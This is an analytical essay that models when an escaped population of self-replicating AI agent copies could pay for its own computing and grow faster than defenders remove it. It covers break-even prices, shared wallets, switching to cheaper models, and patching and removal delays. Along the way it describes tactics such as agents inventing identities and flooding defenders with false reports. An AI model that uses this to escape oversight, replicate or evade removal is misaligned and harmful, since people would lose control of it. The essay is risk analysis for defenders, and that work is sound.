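Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, gives a rare figure for how many tokens an agent uses while trying to earn money. One agent spent 24 hours trying to grow a small iPhone app. It processed 320.7 million input tokens, or about 13 million an hour, which is between the rates for coding agents in the Copilot and TraceLab data. It lost $447, of which $99.50 was working capital and the rest presumably tokens. At the prices of GPT-6 Sol, released two months after the July test, the same tokens would have cost at least 60% less and the loss would have been under $240. Revenue would still have been zero, and without revenue a rogue population can't pay to run even one copy, however cheap tokens get.

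Agents do far better in simulations. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), an agent runs a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days and trades with other agents. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year running vending machines. The table shows CoffeeBench's net income minus token costs to make the results comparable.

| Test | Money | Revenue | Profit or loss |
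|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs, five Claude Fable 5.2 businesses | Real | $698 | −$1,013 |
| Andon Labs, five GPT-6.2 Astra businesses | Real | $0 | −$445 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | Real | $0 | −$3,160 |
| Bottleneck Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol | Real | $0 | −$447 |
| *CoffeeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Simulated | $35,560 | +$15,883 |
| *CoffeeBench*, GPT-6 Astra | Simulated | $45,778 | +$14,253 |

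Tokens cost Claude Sonnet 5.5 only $42 over the 90 days, so halving their price would have raised its profit by about 0.1%. The simulated roaster has suppliers and buyers from the first day, while the real businesses had to find their own customers. Bottleneck Labs' app-selling agent spent most of its day looking for a way to reach potential customers. But the real tests lasted only one to three days, which is very little time for a new business to build a customer base.

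A longer-running case is a Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Cheaper tokens would help noticeably here, because the café has some revenue and spends about as much on tokens.

A few agents already ask strangers for money to keep themselves running. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes agents that people have set up to run independently and take commissions. One emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, to ask for freelance work to pay for its tokens. The $8 Bronsdon paid would run a copy for less than a day in the reference example. Bronsdon paid out of curiosity, and few people would stay curious if such requests became common.

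Copies could also trade with one another. In simulations described in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating began to produce and exchange resources without being told to. Such trade could help a population share out its work, but it would not raise B, because the money to pay a cloud provider has to come from outside the population.

### More copies or more reasoning

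A population can spend its savings on extra copies or on letting each copy use more tokens per task, to reason for longer or check its work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, treats an agent's spending as a limited-budget problem in which the agent should buy the cheapest mix of reasoning and tool use that gives the required quality. A population also has to choose how many copies to run.

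Suppose 1,000 copies each cost $10 a day and earn $12, and the token price halves without affecting earnings. For the same $10,000 a day, the population can run 2,000 copies that each use as many tokens as before, earning $24,000 in total, or 1,000 copies that each use twice as many tokens to reason for longer. If there is work for 2,000 copies, the extra reasoning is the better choice only if it more than doubles what each copy earns. If there is work for only 1,000, it is worthwhile if it raises each copy's daily earnings by more than the $5 it costs.

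In tests, extra reasoning generally brings diminishing returns. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent building serving software at medium effort earned 96% of the simulated income it earned at maximum effort, for 65% of the token cost. The budget for 100 agents at maximum effort would pay for about 154 at medium effort. If there were enough separate jobs for all 154, together they would produce 48% more than the 100.

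The comparison changes when a client pays only for work that meets a standard. If, purely for illustration, Smékal's runs succeeded 10% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting ($0.12 each) and 60% at the highest ($0.56 each), each success would cost $1.20 at the low setting and $0.93 at the high one, so the slower, more expensive copies would earn more per dollar spent.

A very tight budget can also keep a copy from finding work. In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a programmer told two agents that they would "die" when their tokens ran out and that every $100 they earned would buy a million more. Another model simulated the internet for them. The agent that believed it had 10,000 tokens kept calculating what its budget allowed and turned down most options. The one with a million explored widely, invented an identity to sign up for a work platform and transcribed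 five images for a possible $10 tip. Neither earned anything. The token price was about 200 times the $0.50 in the reference example, and both agents suspected a simulation, so these two runs are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. But at $0.50 per million, the $10 tip would have bought 20 million tokens, enough to run a copy for a day.

If finding paid work is the main difficulty, as the real-money tests suggest, extra copies would mostly compete for the same few customers. The population would do better to use the savings from cheaper tokens to let each copy reason more. Defenders who only counted copies would then see no growth, even if each copy was getting better at its work.

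## At what price does a stable population start to grow?

A stable rogue population starts to grow when the average copy earns enough to pay for more than one replacement before defenders shut it down. Until computing is cheap enough for that, a price cut only raises the level at which the population settles. After that, the population multiplies until something else stops it. In the example below, growth starts when a copy's running cost falls below $7 a day. All the example's numbers are illustrative, and only the running cost is backed by good data.

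### The break-even price

Suppose each copy earns at most r0 dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run. A new copy costs s dollars to set up, including accounts, access and initial computing power. Defenders remove a share μ of the copies each day, and the population spends all its surplus on new copies.

Each copy has r0 − c left over per day, which pays for (r0 − c)/s new copies. Subtracting removals gives the daily growth rate:

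growth rate = (r0 − c)/s − μ

The growth rate is zero at the break-even price:

c* = r0 − μs

The population spends μs per copy per day to replace the copies that defenders remove. With r0 = $12, s = $50 and μ = 0.1, replacement costs $5, so c* is $7.

In terms of time, the population grows if copies earn back their $50 start-up cost faster than defenders remove them. If defenders remove 10% of copies a day, a copy lasts ten days on average. At a running cost of $10 a day, a copy makes a daily profit of $2 and needs 25 days to earn back the $50. At $7 it needs exactly ten days, and at $5 about seven.

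*Self-Sovereign Agent* sets two conditions: an agent must earn at least its operating costs to fund itself, and its line must add copies faster than others take them down. The growth rate above combines them, because profit pays for the new copies. In the example, a copy breaks even at $12 a day, but the price must fall to $7 for the population to hold steady. Between those prices, every copy makes a profit, yet the population shrinks unless copies arrive from elsewhere.

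*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for robots that build robots. It divides the rate at which each android produces new ones by the rate at which androids retire. The stock grows by itself if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For rogue copies the ratio is (r0 − c)/(μs), which is 0.4 at $10, 1 at $7 and 1.4 at $5.

A population could also get below its break-even price by switching to a cheaper model. At 20 million tokens a day, a copy costs $8.57 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.31 on GPT-6 Luna. With the other numbers unchanged, a population on Opus would need outside arrivals to survive, while one on Luna would double about every five days. Luna copies would probably earn less than Opus copies, but their population would grow as long as each copy earned more than $5.31 a day.

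### A population that depends on escapes

Above the break-even price, a population can persist only if new copies keep arriving, for instance because agents keep escaping from tests or people keep releasing them. With three arrivals a day, the population levels off where arrivals and purchases together match removals:

N = 3 × s / (c − c*) = 150 / (c − 7)

| Running cost per day | Time to earn back $50 | Daily change without escapes | Stable population with 3 escapes a day |
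|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | Never | −10% | 30 |
| $10.00 | 25 days | −6% | 50 |
| $9.00 | 17 days | −4% | 75 |
| $8.00 | 12.5 days | −2% | 150 |
| $7.50 | 11 days | −1% | 300 |
| $5.00 | 7 days | +4% | None |

A fall in price from $10 to $9 adds 25 copies, while a fall from $9 to $8 adds 75. The same $1 fall has a larger effect near the break-even price because each arriving copy pays for more successors before its line dies out.

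At these prices, the copies could form a nuisance population, which defenders could end by stopping the escapes. If they did so at $10, the 50 copies would halve about every 12 days. At $5, stopping the escapes would not be enough, because the population would still grow by 4% a day and double in about 17 days.

The change at $7 would be hard to see from the number of copies. The table shows where the population settles if the price stays constant, but settling takes longer near the break-even price. The gap between the current population and the level where it settles halves every 12 days at $10 and every 35 days at $8. If the price fell smoothly from $10 to $7 over six months, there would be only about 220 copies on the day the price reached $7, although the formula gives no upper limit at that price. If the price kept falling at the same rate, a month later a copy would cost $6.59 a day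 and the population would be growing by only about 0.8% a day, plus escapes.

### A shared pool of income

A population can keep doubling only if each new copy finds as much income as the last. Suppose instead that all the copies depend on the same clients or victims, who together bring in at most R = $10,000 a day. Up to 833 copies can earn $12 each. Beyond that, they divide the $10,000 between them, and growth stops when the income just covers running and replacement costs:

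K = R / (c + μs)

At $5, the ceiling is 1,000 copies, or 1,015 with three escapes a day. A population of 50 would reach 833 copies in about 50 days, then level off within another two or three weeks.

Even free computing would allow only about 2,000 copies, because replacements would still cost $5 per copy per day. Each dollar's fall in the price of computing therefore has the largest effect near the break-even price. With escapes included, a fall from $8 to $7 raises the stable population from 150 to about 850, while a fall from $7 to zero adds fewer than 1,200 copies.

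The usual form of the logistic equation hides this connection. Tyre's *Rethinking the logistic model* explains that Verhulst's original version had no K. It subtracted a crowding term from the growth rate, and the ceiling was the population at which the two cancelled out. That version suits rogue copies better, since the price of computing affects both how fast they multiply and the size at which their population stops growing.

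### Why the effect fades

When the price of computing falls by 1%, the full cost of keeping a copy in place falls by less than 1%, because replacement costs stay the same. If c falls at a yearly rate of g log points, the ceiling therefore rises at a yearly rate of

g × c / (c + μs)

The fraction is computing's share of the total cost. It is one half when computing costs $5 a day and one sixth when it costs $1. The table shows the ceiling over three years if prices fall fivefold a year, and compares it with the simpler formula K = B / c for the same $10,000 a day.

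| Years | Running cost per day | Computing's share of cost | Ceiling with replacement costs | Ceiling from B / c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | $1.00 | 17% | 1,667 | 10,000 |
| 2 | $0.20 | 4% | 1,923 | 50,000 |
| 3 | $0.04 | 1% | 1,984 | 250,000 |

K = B / c holds only when replacing copies costs nothing, either because defenders remove none or because new ones are free to set up. It gives 32,000 copies for a $10,000 budget on GPT-6 Luna. If replacements cost $5 per copy per day, the same budget supports about 1,900 copies.

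### How long a fall from $10 to $7 takes

A fall from $10 to $7 is ln(10/7) = 0.357 log points. Dividing this by the yearly rate of price decline gives the waiting time in years.

| Rate of decline, log points a year | What it describes | Time from $10 to $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Rising prices | Never |
| 0.07 | Posted prices of unchanged models | 5.1 years |
| 0.10 | The same, including August 2026 | 3.6 years |
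| 0.51 | Quality-adjusted prices across the market | 8 months |
| 0.73 | The same, including August 2026 | 6 months |
| 1.61 | A fivefold fall for copies that can switch models | Under 3 months |

A population that keeps the same model could therefore wait years for a price low enough to grow, while one free to switch models would reach it within months. But a single price cut like OpenAI's 80% reduction for GPT-5.6 Luna could end the wait by immediately lowering the daily running cost from $10 to $2. Rents can also rise. At a running cost of $10 a day, a copy that rents its hardware would lose money after a 28% increase like the one for B200s in 2026.

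These times are sensitive to the other assumptions, because the break-even price is what a copy earns minus what replacement costs, and both amounts are uncertain. If copies earned $11 a day instead of $12, the break-even price would be $6, and the wait with prices falling 0.10 log points a year would grow from 3.6 years to 5.1. If defenders removed 7% of copies a day instead of 10%, the break-even price would be $8.50, and the wait would shrink to 1.6 years. If they removed more than 24% a day, replacement would cost more than a copy could earn, and the population could not grow at any inference price.

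The table also assumes that a copy still earns $12 when computing is cheaper. If income falls in proportion to prices, as it may for copies that sell work, the surplus shrinks too and the population never reaches the threshold.

### Can the population keep up with its ceiling?

A higher ceiling lets a population grow, but the copies need time to multiply. Suppose the ceiling rises by a share a each day, and a population far below it grows by a share m each day. Under the logistic equation, if m is larger than a, the population settles at a constant fraction of the ceiling, 1 − a/m. If m is smaller, the population becomes an ever smaller fraction of the ceiling.

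With a fixed budget and prices falling fivefold a year, the population ceiling, K = B / c, rises by about 0.44% a day. A population that can grow by 4% a day would stay at about 89% of the ceiling, while one that can grow by only 0.3% a day would never catch up. A population that doubles every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulator, would stay almost exactly at the ceiling.

Once the copies in the shared-pool example are dividing the whole $10,000, they close 20% of the gap to the ceiling each day if inference costs $5 a day. Mir and Dubeau (2016) proved in *Linear and Logistic Models with Time Dependent Coefficients* that, under equations of this kind, a population that starts below a rising ceiling stays below it. If the ceiling rises steadily without limit, the gap settles at the ceiling's daily rise divided by the fraction of the gap closed each day. With prices falling fivefold a year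 from $5, the ceiling initially rises by 2.2 copies a day, so the population would trail it by about 11 copies in 1,000. The gap would then shrink as the ceiling levelled off near 2,000.

Sudden price cuts leave a larger gap between the population and its ceiling. If an 80% cut raised the ceiling fivefold overnight, a population at the old ceiling that could grow by 4% a day would need about three months to reach 90% of the new one.

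Ecologists and demographers have studied moving ceilings for decades. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) traces the idea to a 1969 model of US population growth, in which the ceiling rose more slowly than the population could grow. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, let the ceiling rise along an S-shaped curve as new technology spread. A population can then grow in two pulses, first toward the old ceiling and then toward the new one. The histories of the English and Japanese populations appeared to fit this pattern. A rogue population that depended on occasional large price cuts might grow in similar pulses.

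#### When the population moves the ceiling

In those models the ceiling rises regardless of what the population does. In 1995 Joel Cohen published a model in which population growth itself moves the ceiling. DASIL, a data laboratory at Grinnell College, gives the equations as

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = (Condorcet parameter) × dP/dt

P is the population, and the Condorcet parameter is how much each additional person raises the population ceiling. Cohen named it after the French philosopher who expected human ingenuity to solve the problems of a growing population. If the parameter is above 1, each additional person raises the ceiling by more than one person, so growth makes room for further growth.

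A copy that earns $12 a day can support 12/(c + 5) copies, where c is the daily running cost per copy and 5 is the daily replacement cost, both in dollars. That is 0.8 copies when c is $10, 1 at the break-even price of $7, and 1.2 at $5. Once the copies are taking all the income in the shared pool, another copy brings in no new money, so the number it can support drops to zero. Self-sustaining growth therefore requires both cheap computing and income that existing copies aren't already taking.

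Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, points out that Cohen's model is limited because its ceiling can never fall once it has risen. A ceiling that depends on computing prices can fall, because those prices can rise, as GPU rents did in 2026. Hallam and Clark (1981), in *Non-autonomous logistic equations as models of populations in a deteriorating environment*, studied falling ceilings and found that fast-growing populations shrink with them, and go extinct if the environment deteriorates completely. When growth rates are close to zero, the usual logistic equation implausibly keeps the population far above its ceiling.

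The number of rogue copies would be unlikely to stay above a falling ceiling for long, because providers cut off customers who don't pay. A population without savings would shrink almost as soon as rents rose, but when rents fell again it could recover only as fast as it could set up or restart copies. If prices swung up and down, the average population would therefore be smaller than the average ceiling.

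### What happens when copies save money

The break-even price of $7 assumes that the population spends its whole surplus on new copies. If it spent only half, the break-even price would be $2. If it spent less than about 42%, it could not grow even if computing were free.

The closest thing to a working example is a simulation in Dogariu and Pouwelse's *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026). Their software runs servers that share files, hold Bitcoin and check every twelve hours whether to renew their lease or buy another server. The servers follow fixed rules and are not AI agents. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real code on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a hosting market, where each server cost €98 for 30 days.

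With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. In another run, income well above the rent kept roughly 40 to 80 servers alive for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The size of that fleet is weak evidence of carrying capacity, because the experimenters suspended income at 60 servers and resumed it at 40 to avoid overloading their computer.

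These servers save much of their money. By default, a server buys another only if it would still have enough for 90 days of its own rent. For rogue copies, the effect of such a reserve depends on whether the other copies recover it when defenders shut a copy down. Suppose each copy must hold ten days of running costs. If the others recover the money, the break-even price stays at $7, but growth at a price of $5 slows from 4% to 2% a day. If the money is lost with the copy, the break-even price drops to $3.50.

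When one of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers has less than two days of rent left, it passes its Bitcoin to the richest surviving server. A copy that defenders shut down without warning could not do that, so its money would be lost unless other copies also had the keys to its wallet.

Separate wallets are a disadvantage even if copies want no reserve. A copy that has to save $50 by itself may be shut down when it has saved only $40. If it needs T days to save enough, the expected number of copies it buys in its lifetime is

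1 / (e^(μT) − 1)

This equals 1 when T is about 6.9 days, which requires a running cost of about $4.79. At $5, copies with a shared wallet would double every 17 days, but copies with separate wallets would slowly die out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that at least partly shared wallets will appear before fully independent ones, because they let a developer take some of the profit. But whoever controls a fully shared wallet can stop the whole population by emptying it.

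### Copies that differ from one another

The simulated servers also differed in how cautious they were with money, and each new server inherited its parent's caution with a small random change. While they had income, the less cautious half bought new servers about 50% faster (0.029 a day, compared with 0.020 for the other half), and they did not die faster when income stopped. Selection favoured spending over saving in that run, so a population that started out cautious might move closer to full reinvestment over time. A run with longer gaps in income could favour caution instead.

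Differences in earnings could matter more. Suppose one copy in ten earns $30 a day and the others earn $10, so the average is still $12. If each copy costs $10 a day to run, a population that shares its money cannot replace its losses. But if the high earners keep their own money and can pass on their clients or methods to new copies, their line has a surplus of $20 a day per copy. Under the basic growth formula, that line would grow by 30% a day until it ran out of customers. Copies of the same model could earn different amounts because they hold different accounts or have learned different things about a market.

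The population's break-even price would then depend on its most profitable group of agents. Judged by average income, a population could look safely below the threshold for growth when one group was already above it.

### Start-up costs that fall

The ceiling of about 2,000 copies depends on start-up costs staying at $50, but some of that is computing, which gets cheaper. At TraceLab's $14.50 per active hour, the 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade measured for one replication would cost about $7 to $15, and failed attempts would add to that.

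If $10 of the $50 fell in proportion to the running cost, the break-even price would rise only from $7 to $7.27. If the whole $50 did, the break-even price would rise to $8, and the ceiling would double every time prices halved and would not be limited to 2,000. The effect of falling prices therefore fades only if accounts, identity checks and access to machines remain expensive after computing becomes cheap.

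### Copies that work together

The removal rate could also change, because defenders can use cheaper AI too and a larger population may be easier to spot. Teamwork could help the copies, but in the model so far, a copy earns no more in a large population than in a small one.

The closest published model is by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Their copies spread by breaking into computers or stealing access, so the price of computing does not appear. Over each round of attempts, the population changes by

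N × (κq − μ)

Here q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of copies that a success adds, and μ is the share of copies lost per round. If copies work alone, the population grows when q exceeds μ/κ, however many copies there are. This is the same kind of threshold as the break-even price, with hacking skill in place of profit.

If the copies search for weaknesses together and share what they find, q rises with the size of the group. A population can then have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the critical size is about 463 copies.

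Crawley and Tanaka assume that the share of copies lost is constant and that machines never become scarce. They do not estimate a critical size for current agents, because the data don't exist. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents.

Adding teamwork to the price model makes growth start earlier as prices fall. Suppose each copy earns $12 a day in a population of fewer than 100 and $15 in a larger one. With three escapes a day, the small population reaches 100 copies if the price stays below $8.50 for long enough. The larger population breaks even at $10, so growth starts at $8.50 instead of $7. Growth would continue even if the price went back up to $9, so a temporary discount could have a lasting effect.

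### Which numbers have data behind them

| Quantity | Value in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost, c | $10 a day | Good for programming: published token counts and list prices |
| Income, r0 | $12 a day | Weak: a few short tests, mostly with no revenue |
| Removal rate, μ | 10% a day | Indirect: typical detection times for intrusions suggest about 7% |
| Start-up cost, s | $50 | Almost none, apart from replication times and server rents |
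| Escapes | 3 a day | None |
| Shared pool, R | $10,000 a day | Loose estimates from fraud losses |

The shared pool could be much larger than $10,000 a day. METR estimated in 2024 that 5% of the market for business email compromise would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An income of $200 million a year is about $548,000 a day, enough for about 55,000 copies at a running cost of $5. But agents might not take that share.

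Income per copy is the biggest gap, because every dollar of income raises the break-even price by a dollar. Besides the tests with real money, *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. With replacement costs of $5 per copy per day, a population whose copies earn less than that has no break-even price, because it would shrink even if computing were free.

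## Do cheaper tokens help defenders as much as rogue agents?

Cheaper tokens probably help defenders at least as much as rogue agents when the task is finding something, such as a flaw in software or an account that a rogue copy uses. Searching mostly takes computing, which defenders buy at the same falling prices and with far more money. Cheaper tokens help defenders less with removing copies, because removal often has to wait for people, and lower token prices don't make people work faster.

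### Why cheap tokens might cancel out

Suppose defenders spend $1 million a day on AI and a rogue population spends $10,000. Defenders then buy 100 tokens for every one the population buys, whatever tokens cost. If the price halves, both sides get twice as many tokens and the ratio stays the same. Defenders can then scan twice as much code, traffic and account activity for the same money.

Defenders have money to spend. In August 2026, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). At $10,000 a day, the reference population would take almost ten years to spend that much. Defenders can also use better models. Anthropic now lets customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and see the results, but doesn't give them direct access to the model.

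In tests, AI does well at defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* set agents directly against each other, and *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports the results of 23 such contests. Defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted only if it kept services running and prevented every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* calls that an equilibrium, though 23 contests may be too few to detect a difference.

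The contests also left out most of what slows defence. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) recommends that future tests add staged patch releases and conflicts between software packages. An agent in a contest can immediately change the machine it defends, while a hospital first has to check that a patch won't break anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors also lack standard ways to check that AI tools are reliable, which attackers don't need.

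*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model, gives another reason why equal prices might not mean equal gains. Attackers can study the defences they meet and aim their own AI at them, which reduces the value of each dollar spent on defence. Cheap AI makes this adaptation cheaper. Attackers also benefit from having many systems to choose between, but in the model, defenders can cancel that advantage by combining the warning signs from all of those systems. This should work well against a rogue population, because copies of one AI model are likely to behave alike. But no single organisation sees enough of the signs, so companies would have to share data.

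### How much faster removal has to get

In the earlier worked example, each copy earns $12 a day and costs $50 to set up, defenders remove 10% of copies a day, and the break-even price is $7. If cheaper defence raises the removal rate to 14%, the break-even price falls to

c* = 12 − 0.14 × 50 = $5

A price fall from $7 to $5 would then leave the population exactly where it was, neither growing nor shrinking. In general, defenders offset a price fall if

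rise in μ = fall in c / s

With a start-up cost of $50, defenders must raise the daily removal rate by two percentage points to offset each dollar cut from the daily running cost. The same increase keeps the population ceiling constant when copies share a fixed pool of income. If the daily running cost fell fivefold in a year, from $7 to $1.40, defenders would have to raise the removal rate from 10% to 21.2%, not far below the 24% that stops growth at any price.

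Defenders can also make new copies more expensive to set up, for example with stricter identity checks. Raising the start-up cost from $50 to $70 lowers the break-even price to $5, just as the higher removal rate does. The break-even price depends on the product of the start-up cost and the removal rate, so raising each by about 18% also lowers it to $5. But if cheap tokens helped copies pass identity checks and the start-up cost fell to about $36, the break-even price would return to $7 despite the 14% removal rate.

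### Searching and waiting

Whether cheaper tokens raise the removal rate enough depends on how much of the ten days that an average copy lasts is spent searching for it. Suppose that the search time falls in proportion to the token price, and that the rest of the ten days is waiting, which doesn't get shorter. A hosting company may need a person to read the complaint, police may need a court order, and a provider in another country may not answer.

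The table compares the removal rate that would stop growth with the rate defenders would reach. The split between searching and waiting is illustrative.

| Running cost per day | Rate needed to stop growth | Rate with no waiting | Rate with 2 days' waiting | Rate with 5 days' waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $5 | 14% | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| $2 | 20% | 35% | 23% | 16% |
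| $1 | 22% | 70% | 32% | 18% |
| Free | 24% | No limit | 50% | 20% |

If removing rogue agents involves no waiting for people, defenders keep up at first as prices fall, then get far ahead. With two days of waiting, the rogue population can grow while the price of computing is between about $3.25 and $7, but shrinks again below $3.25. With five days, it grows at every price below $7. If removal involves more than about four days of waiting, defenders can't catch up however far token prices fall, unless they cut the waiting.

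The time it takes to shut down a copy probably depends on where it runs. A company that sells tokens can close an account on its own system within minutes of deciding to. A copy on a hijacked machine may last until the owner cleans the machine, and a copy on a rented server abroad may last until somebody persuades the hosting company to remove it.

The time human intruders go undetected gives a rough idea of how long rogue copies might last. *M-Trends 2026*, from the security company Mandiant, reports that intruders in its 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). The median was 122 days for espionage and also 122 days for North Koreans working in IT jobs. These workers are perhaps the closest human parallel to copies that sell their work, since they typically get hired remotely under false names.

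If defenders removed each copy as soon as they detected it, a 14-day median would mean a removal rate of about 5% a day and a break-even price of about $9.50. A 122-day median would mean 0.6% a day and about $11.70, so almost any copy that made a profit would belong to a growing population. These medians come from cases serious enough for a company to call in investigators, so they may be unrepresentative. Still, intruders lasted longer in 2025 even as AI got much cheaper. Kutscher attributes the longer stays to attackers getting better at evading defences. But companies also detected 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43%.

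### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

The best evidence on the bottleneck comes from software flaws. Rogue agents can use these flaws to break into machines, so patching them raises the start-up cost of a copy that runs on hijacked hardware.

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

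By November the queue was much longer. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software:

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so the low patch rate doesn't mean most of the reports were wrong. But 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review.

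VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports fewer fixes. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its ledger, while the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, found that the 217 figure counts ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released. The larger number seems the better measure of patches. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. On either count, far more flaws were found than fixed.

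Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic says this is largely because companies don't have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. That suggests the delay depends more on who has to act than on the price or quality of the AI. By the same logic, a cloud provider could remove rogue copies from its own machines much faster than an outsider could get them removed.

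Cheap tokens can also slow down human defenders. A language model can write a plausible but false security report in seconds, and an expert may need hours or days to reject it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research estimating that flooding a team with such reports costs a thousandth as much as dealing with them. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped all work from September 17 to October 6. According to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026), unpaid volunteers do most of the security work for JavaScript software and needed a rest. Since October 26, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has accepted reports of less serious flaws only in public. A flood of false complaints could similarly delay a hosting company's abuse staff and lower the removal rate.

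### Time from disclosure to attack

Organisations that use software are also slow to install patches that already exist. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% in 2024, CyberScoop reported. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports that, according to the security firm Qualys, organisations fell further behind attackers even though they closed 6.5 times as many cases after four years.

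Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Google found that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In Mandiant's latest report it was minus seven days, so attacks now start, on average, a week before the patch is released. Faster patching can't prevent those early attacks, but it can limit how far they spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports a finding by the security company Rapid7 that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five.

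It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. Most of the data come from 2025, before the surge in AI bug-finding, and Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The first figures from 2026 are less alarming than the earlier trend. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used 23% of newly exploited flaws by the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, about as many as before. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

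Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. So far, AI seems to have created much more work for defenders without creating a comparable number of new openings for attackers. That could change, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

### A risk model of AI-enabled worms

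*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, examines when AI would help attackers more than defenders. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The study covers worms that destroy data, such as NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017. Such a worm resembles a rogue AI population running on hijacked machines, except that it doesn't need hardware that can run a large model.

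| Step | Whom AI helps more |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear, since both sides can do it |
| Turning a flaw into a working attack | Attackers |
| Writing patches | Defenders |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to about three months |
| Fixing flaws before software goes on sale | Defenders, after about 6–12 months |

The fourth step, getting patches onto users' machines, decides the short-term result because AI speeds it up less than it can speed up writing attacks and patches. Halstead and Righetti think that users of popular software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. They therefore expect a new model with better hacking skills to increase the risk from worms during that period. Later, software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions, and either attackers or defenders could have the advantage.

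That reasoning treats each new model as an isolated event. If a better or cheaper model comes out every few months, as in 2026, a new period of higher risk could begin before defenders benefit from the previous model.

The study also asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to consider a world in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful attacks that worms need. The median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median forecaster put it at 15%. Both figures were at least three times as high as without that help. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, all before Mythos, so the size of the increase is only a rough estimate. The scenario also concerns AI's capabilities rather than its price, though falling prices would give more attackers access to the same skill.

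### Refusing to sell computing

Whatever computing costs, providers can limit a rogue population's access to it by refusing to sell. If the population can turn to a less careful seller, the refusal works like a price increase. In the worked example, a 40% markup from that seller would cancel a fall from $7 to $5. If there is no other seller, the population is limited to the machines it already has, like one that runs on hijacked hardware.

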